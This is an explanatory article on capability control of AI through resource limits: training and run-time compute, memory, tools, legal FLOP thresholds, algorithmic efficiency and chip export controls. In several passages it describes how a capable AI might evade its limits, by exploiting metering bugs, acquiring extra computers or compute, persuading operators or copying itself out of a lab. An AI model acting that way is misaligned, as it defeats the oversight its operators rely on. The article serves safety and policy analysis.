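# Limiting AI Capabilities by Limiting Resources: Compute, Time, Memory, Tools and Actions

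## What it means to limit an AI system by its resources

A resource limit on an AI system is an enforced cap on the computing power used to produce it, the computing power and time it runs on, its memory, the tools it can use, or the number of actions it can take. The aim is to leave the system unable to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed such measures as capability control, which restricts what a system can do, as distinct from motivation selection, which tries to give the system goals that serve human interests. Capability control appeals to people who doubt that anyone can check a machine's goals. Its drawback is that the resources that make a system dangerous are often the ones that make it useful.

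### Models, agents and what they run on

Most of the systems discussed here are built around a language model, a program that takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes which token should come next. The program appends that token and repeats the step until the answer is complete. What it computes depends on its weights, a very large set of stored numbers. The developer sets the weights during training, first by having the model predict enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors (pretraining), then by further rounds on narrower tasks. The weights stay fixed at run time, when people use the finished model. Compute in both stages is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The developer uses training compute once per model, while run-time compute grows with every token.

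A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, sees the results and acts again. The scaffold is the ordinary software that runs the loop. If the model writes a request to run code, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the model from the agent, and both from the deployed service, which adds infrastructure, permissions and an organization responsible for it. How much autonomy, memory or access the whole system has cannot be inferred from the generality of its model. They also warn against mistaking responsiveness for learning. A model can respond to new information without any change to its weights, and the information lasts beyond the interaction only if the surrounding software stores it.

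### Capability as a function of resources

We can define a system's capability for one kind of task, such as finding flaws in software, and one success rate, such as half of all attempts. If we rank tasks of that kind by difficulty, the capability C(r₁, ..., rₙ) is the hardest level the system reaches at that rate with at most r₁ of the first resource, r₂ of the second, and so on. Each r is a resource axis, a quantity someone could in principle measure. More of a resource should never lower C, provided the operator can leave the surplus unused.

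This is why we can't say how capable a model is without stating its resources. Suppose one operator allows a model a few hundred tokens and a single try, while another gives the same model ten thousand tries and a program that checks each result. The two operators will report very different abilities. *Beyond Compute* (2025) argues that training compute no longer captures what a model can do, partly because OpenAI's o1 and o3, two early models that reason at length before they respond, do better on reasoning tasks the longer they reason. A test result is therefore one point on C, and a developer who finds a model harmless on a small budget has learned rather little about the same model on a large one.

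The idea is older than language models. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* lists computation time, memory and numerical accuracy as an agent's computational limits, and defines bounded rationality as choosing the best action the agent can find within them. In its example, an agent spends ten minutes working out which action would have been best ten minutes earlier. Time therefore limits an agent that acts in the world even when its total computation is unrestricted.

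Sienicki and Sienicki give a broader function, in which an AI's potential for consequential action depends on its capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence. They don't specify the function's form or scale, and they caution that the factors need not be independent and that raising one need not raise the danger. An operator can grant some of these factors, such as access, but can only discover others, such as strategic competence. Only factors of the first kind belong among the r's when setting limits. *option control*, an essay on restricting what an AI could do if it tried to take over, similarly distinguishes an agent's capabilities from its environment, which together determine its options. A cap on training compute limits the capabilities, while taking away a tool changes the environment and leaves the model unchanged.

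### One run, one system, or everything

A resource limit can apply to three things, the smallest of which is a single run. *SkillEffect* (2026) describes agent tools that run under a fixed memory cap, 24 MiB (about 25 million bytes) in its tests, with each run's peak memory use recorded. This is about as firm as a resource limit gets, but it applies only to the tool, and the model that calls the tool runs elsewhere with far more memory.

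The deployed system is the level above the single run, and it consists of all the runs that one operator has going and whatever they share. If each run may use a million tokens, ten thousand runs may use ten billion between them, and if they can pass notes to one another, the per-run limit is a poor guide to what they could do together. Whether they can pass notes depends on storage. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) observes that digital systems keep memory physically distinct, which lets a designer separate the performance of one task from learning that accumulates across tasks. A per-run limit is useful if the designer has actually made that separation, but if runs write to a common file, the limit needs to apply to their total use.

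In the widest sense, the system being limited is everything that a developer runs, or everything that runs anywhere. At this scale, resources are measured as shares of a company's chips. In the model of AI development in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lab at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Even a perfectly enforced limit on one system doesn't limit a competitor's system. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on control, warns that an unconstrained AI is liable to overtake the controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful.

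### The safety argument, premise by premise

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written out their reasons for thinking a system acceptably safe, in a document known as a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, break such a document down into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that join the two. One of their sample claims is that a model cannot perform some harmful task. For a resource limit, the argument behind that claim has three premises:

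1. The harm needs at least a certain amount of some resource.
2. An enforced limit keeps the system below that amount.
3. No other resource can make up the difference.

Let H be the level of capability at which the harm becomes possible, and let L be the limit on the first resource. Premise 1 is that C stays below H until r₁ reaches some threshold, with the other resources at their current levels. Premise 2 is that r₁ never exceeds L and that L is below the threshold. Premise 3 is much more demanding, because it requires C(L, r₂, ..., rₙ) to stay below H for every combination of the other resources that the system, or anyone helping it, could obtain.

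*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* illustrates all three premises with an extreme case. The Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, has 64 KiB of memory, enough for about 65,000 characters. That is too little for fluent language or complicated simulations, and the author has trouble imagining any program on it that could be a dangerous general AI. Premise 1 therefore seems to hold, and so does premise 2, since the memory is a fixed part of the machine. Added hardware can weaken the limit, however. A cassette player that works only when a person presses the button changes little, but a disk drive under the computer's own control amounts to extra, slower memory, and enough networked machines might add up to general AI. Even for a Commodore 64, the author would want precautions such as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case a program found a way to transmit.

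Each step of the argument is harder to apply to real systems. Premise 1 needs a number, which has to come from tests because, as Lee and colleagues stress, developers discover what a model can do after training rather than specifying it beforehand. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) find it conceivable that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If so, a threshold set at human-level ability could be far too high.

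Premise 2 depends partly on the task. *the advantage of not being open ended* describes a program that can improve other programs, including itself, and is told to improve a chess program as much as it can. The instruction doesn't stop it from improving its own abilities first, and its designers would struggle to predict how long it would spend on that. More resources would always help with such a task, so a capable enough system has reason to look for ways around its limit, such as a bug in the metering software, a second computer or a persuadable operator. It has much less reason to do so when the task has a natural end, like solving one chess problem.

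Two invented cases show why premise 3 matters. In the first, capability is the product of two resources, and the harm requires a capability of 100. The system has 20 units of one resource and 10 of the other, so its capability is 200. Capping the first resource at 5 units reduces capability to 50, but doubling the second to 20 units brings it back to 100, which makes the harm possible again even though the cap is still being obeyed. In the second case, capability equals the smaller of the two resources, so a cap of 5 on one keeps capability at 5 or less no matter how much of the other is added. Real resources presumably fall somewhere between these cases. Where they fall is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one pair of resources to the next.

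### Relevance and controllability

Any resource that someone proposes to limit has to pass two tests. The first is relevance, which is how much the capability of concern falls when the resource is limited and everything else is free to adjust. People tend to leave out that adjustment. In the product case, the cap seems to remove three quarters of the capability, from 200 to 50, but doubling the second resource brings it back to 100, half the original level. An experiment that restricts one resource and holds the rest fixed will usually overstate relevance and never understate it.

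Controllability is how well someone can measure the resource, withhold it, and keep the limit in force. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of read-only access to a database, which prevents the system from modifying the database directly. They add that the effectiveness of access restrictions depends on which other channels remain, since a person or a connected system may offer another route to the same effect. This concern also falls under premise 3, so the tests are not fully independent. A limit can remain formally in force but lose its relevance if the system has such a route.

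A resource can be highly relevant to an AI system's capabilities but hard to control. Better algorithms, for example, let a system do more with the same hardware, but an idea is very hard to ration once several people have it. Training compute has been considered easier to control. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes it as the commonly used criterion for judging which AI systems carry critical risks, but argues for judging agents by how far they operate on their own. *Beyond Compute* also questions how controllable training compute is, because newer methods spread training over many scattered machines, which makes it harder to monitor. A resource's relevance and controllability can therefore change as the technology does.

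### Early versions: stunting, artificial stupidity, bounded services

Bostrom called this approach stunting. His examples, according to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), are slow hardware, less memory and restricted data. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because a system stunted too much would be just another unintelligent piece of software, while one stunted too little might overcome its limits. He also doubted that restricting the data would work, since a system given only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about the rest of the world from implications that people had missed.

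The dilemma is worst when a system can be limited only through a single setting. *Superintelligence 13* raises the question of whether the right amount of stunting is easier or harder to find when a system has many capabilities, each at its own level. With many resources to limit and many capabilities, some combination of limits might keep the dangerous capabilities low while leaving the others high.

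In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) surveyed human limits and turned them into specifications for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human thought. They wanted the AGI to be no more capable than an average person. They judged more than 10 GB of storage unsafe, reasoning that compressed English Wikipedia took up about 12 GB and a machine that stored it would have direct access to all human knowledge. For short-term memory, they proposed two or three pointers into the long-term store, based on the psychologist George Miller's finding that people hold about seven things in mind. They also wanted the machine to take longer over more complicated choices, as people do.

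They acknowledged that the hardware limits would achieve little alone. A machine held to human speed might still think better than a human, and it might buy more computing power online. Even a cap on operations per second below the brain's own rate might not hold it to human performance, because the brain may not have evolved to use its operations efficiently, and a better algorithm could do more with fewer. They therefore proposed adding software limits, including a ban on self-modification and a set of deliberate human biases. One of these, a tendency to plan badly, was meant to make any takeover attempt fail. They conceded that a system this constrained might not be generally intelligent, and that the design assumes AGI will come from imitating the brain with neural networks. The figures are best read as a worked example of how to set thresholds, because the method derives them from what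 people can do and not from what a catastrophe would require.

Drexler expects limits to come from economics as much as from safety engineering. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a task, and notes that a competitive system must deliver results in bounded time and with bounded resources. Pressure to reduce model size, training time and running costs will tend to remove any capacity that does not serve the task. He also holds that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks. Inference can fill only some of the gaps; no one could deduce a Wikipedia article from physics. Bostrom worried more about how much a system might infer, but he and Drexler differ mainly over how clever a system to plan for. The weakness in Drexler's argument is that competition removes unneeded capacity, whether or not it is dangerous. Where a paid task requires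 broad planning and wide access, the same pressure would increase both.

### Bounded AI and its main objection

*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz Bagiński, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the idea. It describes a space with one dimension for each capability and two thresholds. A system above the lower threshold delivers much of the benefit that people hope for from superintelligence, while combinations of capabilities above the higher one become catastrophic. Bagiński calls the region between them the Goldilocks Zone. A system in this zone would be strong in its own domain and weak elsewhere. His example is a drug-discovery assistant that must be able to read the literature, design experiments and correct faults as the experiments run, but must not be good at modeling human psychology or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself out of the laboratory.

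Bagiński's limits apply to capabilities, and restricting resources is one of several ways to impose them. He counts the capabilities of the joint system, which includes the model, its scaffold, filters and human overseers. A scaffold can expand what the model does, while monitoring can reduce it. Measures that reduce it work only if the model lacks the capabilities needed to get around them. Premise 2 therefore depends on what it is supposed to secure, because enforcement gets harder as the system gets more capable.

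The main objection is that useful and dangerous capabilities may not be separable. A commenter on the essay agreed that a system would be ideal if it could reason very well in a narrow domain but couldn't reason about how to take over the world. With present understanding, the commenter said, it seems hard to build a system with the first ability and not the second. Bagiński had already discussed this problem in the essay. He defines a high-risk domain as one where the beneficial capabilities are hard to disentangle from the damaging ones, and he thinks such domains are common, with medical research and safety-critical software among them.

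Bagiński supports his case for separation with three examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. A model for drug research can be trained without material on politics or society. The language models of early 2025 had uneven abilities; o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but could still fail to play tic-tac-toe optimally. AlphaFold is by far the best of these examples. The language models are weak evidence, partly because far stronger ones have since appeared, and partly because an accidental weakness at tic-tac-toe doesn't show that developers can create a weakness where they need one. Bagiński did not know how long the unevenness would last.

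The objection also applies to some resources more than others. Every capability depends on compute and time, so capping them reduces useful and dangerous capabilities together, which brings back Bostrom's dilemma. Limits on tools and information are more selective. For example, denying an AI laboratory assistant a channel to the outside world reduces its capacity for harm more than its ability to do chemistry.

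### The question as a research problem

Several researchers have posed parts of this question. Bagiński's open problems include whether the Goldilocks Zone exists, how large it is, and how to measure it. *information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* examines whether restricting the number of bits an AI has about its surroundings puts a fundamental limit on its influence over them, and mentions capping its computing speed or restarting it every second as alternatives. Critch and Krueger include predictive models of bounded rationality among their twenty-nine research directions for existential safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence as a priority, for instance by sandboxing, which restricts the ways an agent can act directly on the world. It also notes that existing methods for avoiding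 hazardous capabilities are not always reliable, or competitive in practical use.

Each of these addresses one aspect of the problem: bits of information, computational limits, or a property such as autonomy. Premise 3 requires knowing how C changes when several resources vary at once, and nobody has yet fully worked that out.

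## Training compute

Lawmakers have usually used training compute when setting a numerical threshold to separate potentially dangerous AI models from ordinary ones. It comes from expensive chips that can be counted, and researchers understand its effect on a model better than that of any other resource. Its main weakness as a measure is that the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

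### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute from two numbers, the model's parameters N (another word for its weights) and the tokens D that it trains on:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per weight for each token. To predict a token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much, or another 4. Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network, so N counts only the weights each token uses.

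The rule works well for pretraining but less well for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favor whatever succeeded. Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating the attempts.

### What ten times more compute buys

Pretraining lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means about as much uncertainty as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

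In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L stands for the loss, not a limit as before. E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little training text.

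The constants that Hoffmann's team published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colors off a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The published error margins were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors traced the problem to a fitting program that stopped too early. The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20:

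L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model with 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0498 + 0.0448 = 1.912. With ten times the compute, the developer does best to raise parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.2 each, which lowers the loss to 1.8172 + 0.0334 + 0.0294 = 1.880 and perplexity from 6.77 to 6.55. This removes about a third of the loss above 1.8172, the part that training can reduce, and another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left. If the developer had only the original 5.8 trillion tokens, adding parameters could never bring the loss below 1.862. These sizes are far outside the range of models used to fit the formula, so the exact figures are uncertain.

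A drop of 0.03 is small, but small drops in loss have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the formula predicts only loss. It doesn't show at what loss a model becomes able to help build a weapon, so the number that premise 1 needs still has to come from tests.

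### Thresholds in law

A regulator deciding which models deserve scrutiny needs a measure that developers can calculate before training begins and that doesn't depend on the choice of tests. Training compute meets both conditions. It also tracks cost, so a compute threshold exempts small companies and most university groups.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission grants an exception, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

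The American threshold is 10^26 operations. It first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California used the same threshold in a state law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. New York also used it in its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025.

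A developer may train as far above these thresholds as it likes if it accepts the resulting duties, so none of them is a resource limit in the sense used so far. But a real cap on training compute would have the same problem as the thresholds.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed number

If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the FLOP, a developer held to 10^26 FLOP can train a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) defines effective compute as the actual training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, and the law constrains only the actual compute.

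*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the gain from better algorithms. In its data on models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed halves three times in two years, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP would then allow results that had required 8 × 10^26 FLOP when the limit was set.

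Most newer estimates show faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one's capability with less training compute, and also fits a statistical model to the whole data set. Its main estimate is a sixfold gain per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors strict limits on AI development. It tracks how the least training compute used to reach each level of capability has fallen over time. A weighted average over the levels gives a 60-fold gain per year, while the median level gives 16-fold. After reviewing all of these estimates, Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

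| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | What a limit of 10^26 FLOP allows after two years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 8 × 10^26 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10^28 |
| MIRI | 60× | 3.6 × 10^29 |

The estimates vary enormously because the data are poor. Companies seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, so each trend line is fitted to only a handful of points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that one comparison implies a more than 200-million-fold gain in compute efficiency. Statistical models avoid such implausible results but rely on their own assumptions. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 estimate could be up to nine times too fast, because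 it treats all labs as equally good at any given date.

Some recent estimates are slower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold per year, although the most important of the four concerns the compute for running a model, not for training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithms improve two- to sixfold per year and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold. Together, these trends raise effective compute by a factor of 10 to 30 each year. A perfectly enforced cap would stop the growth in actual compute but not the gains from algorithms.

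### Do better algorithms need more compute?

That last step assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace under a cap. There is some evidence that they wouldn't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, swapped out its modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the actual advantage was 7.9-fold.

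They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the efficiency gap widened with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching one target loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Correcting the balance between parameters and data, as Hoffmann's team did, multiplies that by 3.7, and the other improvements they included multiply it by a further 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. For very small training runs, all known improvements together give less than a 100-fold gain.

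Much of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from running a few old ideas on ever more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Under a cap, developers would lose the gains that come from scaling up, so the eight-month halving would overstate how quickly the cap loses its force. Developers would also find it harder to discover new ideas whose benefits appear only in large runs.

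*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the two possibilities as simple formulas, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T. If T is capped at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 then raises capability from 100 to 10,000. The alternative is that capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Under the same cap, capability reaches 100 when A is 10 and stays there however much A increases. Premise 3 can hold for algorithms only under the second formula.

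There are several reasons not to rely on the second formula. Gundlach's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues tested for algorithms that change the slope of the scaling curve and judged the effect negligible, but their data may have been too sparse to detect it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If so, researchers working under a cap would look for methods that suit the cap. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose over the year to early 2026 with little growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress requires larger training runs.

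### Distillation, data and reinforcement learning

One explanation is that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared models and data sets from 2019 and 2025. The models were GPT-2 and OLMo-2, and the data sets were about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit and carefully filtered scrapes of the whole internet. The data accounted for more of the improvement, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data at no more than threefold, but regard that figure as highly uncertain. The disagreement matters little for a compute limit, because filtered text raises capability without adding compute to the final training run and is easy to copy.

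Distillation is a more direct way around a limit. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Training on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, works similarly. The usual compute figure covers only the student. The EU's law counts the generation of synthetic data toward a model's total but does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

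However, distillation requires a teacher model. Epoch AI observes that if nobody has trained a model beyond 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't give access to higher ones. A limit on all developers is therefore much less vulnerable to distillation than a limit on some developers while others train larger models and sell access to them. Some of the catch-up in the fastest estimates above may also come from small models learning from larger ones.

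Reinforcement learning can raise a model's capability without a teacher model. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although they also cost more to run. A regulator who watched only pretraining would have missed these gains. Laws that count all training compute do better, but the total can still fall while capability rises. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

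### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that outsiders overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some had used considerably less. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

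IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported the policy side of the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some strong models, and rules that relied on it had already failed to cover the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing models. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The company thinks its training is more efficient than its rivals', so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of them. This makes the statement more credible, though the company also benefits from a reputation for efficiency.

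Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, assuming that the company rents Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and uses them at 40 percent of their top speed. Most of the money must therefore go to running models for customers, to experiments and to other training. A limit on the size of a single run would not restrict any of these uses, so some proposals, discussed later, would limit a developer's research compute as a whole.

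On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news really bad for plans to base an international agreement on counting chips. One such plan, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. A reply by 2001zhaozhao concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long. Vladimir Nesov was less worried because McCandlish had said "most", which leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If a Fable-level model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP. These figures are one forum member's guesses. Still, a limit needs to track the compute behind the capability of concern, and an average over a year's models doesn't give that.

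### Keeping hold of the chips

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues make the classic case for controlling compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They identify three properties of compute that data and algorithms mostly lack. Compute is detectable, because a large training run fills a data center and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver. It is also quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and can be counted. A concentrated supply chain makes control easier. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that efficient algorithms and small specialized models could escape such controls.

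Under the assumptions used for the price above, a training run of 10^26 FLOP requires about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That many chips are hard to hide in one place, but there are at least three ways around the controls.

Smuggling makes compute less excludable. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand such chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in working clusters, they could support almost five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and assembling a large cluster from these purchases would take considerable organization.

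Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting access to data centers in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. This shifts control from where the chips are to who uses them, so data centers have to know who is really renting. Customers can avoid notice by using front companies or splitting the work among several providers.

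Splitting a single training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange large amounts of data at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips train separately for a while before the groups exchange their results. In tests with eight groups, it cut communication 500-fold. The following year, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the 6ND rule, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,700 times less than 10^26. The run showed that the technique works, though at a scale far below what the thresholds cover. Training split across sites is harder to detect, but each site still has to obtain chips.

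All three ways around the controls become easier as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a result that once took 29,000 H100s for 100 days would take about 3,600 of them two years later. At Epoch AI's rate of a tenfold reduction each year, it would take 290, or 37 servers of eight chips each. An inspector can find the original cluster from its electricity use, but 37 servers in a commercial data center would be very hard to tell apart from any other tenant's.

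## Compute used at run time: tokens, samples and copies

A cap on training compute applies before a model exists, but what the finished model can do also depends on how much compute it uses on each task at run time. There are three ways to use more. The model can reason longer before it answers or acts. It can attempt the same task many times, provided that a person or program picks the best attempt. Or many copies can work at once and share what they find. All three use the same weights, so none of them adds to the training compute counted under current laws.

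### What a token costs

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, the same as predicting one in training. For N active parameters and T tokens:

run-time compute ≈ 2 × N × T

A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 10^7 tokens therefore uses 2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule leaves out the compute used to refer back to earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) accounts for it by adding 2 × layers × width × text length to N, the number of active parameters, where width is how many numbers represent each token. With 100 layers, a width of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of earlier text, the extra term is 2 × 10^11, which triples the compute per token. Many newer models have designs that reduce this extra compute.

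Training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating a token takes about 2N, so the compute used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. If the model above was trained on 2 × 10^12 tokens, the same compute could generate 6 × 10^12, enough for 600,000 runs of 10^7 tokens each. If training took 100 days, the same chips could generate about 700,000 tokens a second for another 100 days, enough to run 14,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, but anyone with enough chips to train a model can still run thousands of copies of it.

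### Many attempts and a way to choose

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success and 300 attempts give 95 percent. In general, reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

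Brown and colleagues showed early on that a model can solve more problems when it gets more attempts at each. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with freely available weights, fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real faults in published software in one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one repair passed the tests for 56 percent of the faults, while the best system of the time managed 43 percent in a single attempt. Five attempts per fault solved 29.6 percent for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7 percent for $51 with one attempt per fault. These models are long out of date, but the method works with any model that has some chance of success. It did not help the small Pythia models, which failed every problem in a set of programming contests even with 10,000 attempts at each.

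The formula misleads when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about one half. With p = 0.5 and k = 6, the formula gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success, but GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds of the tasks. When it isn't known which kind of task the model has been given, the attempts are correlated, because each failure makes it more likely that the next attempt will fail too.

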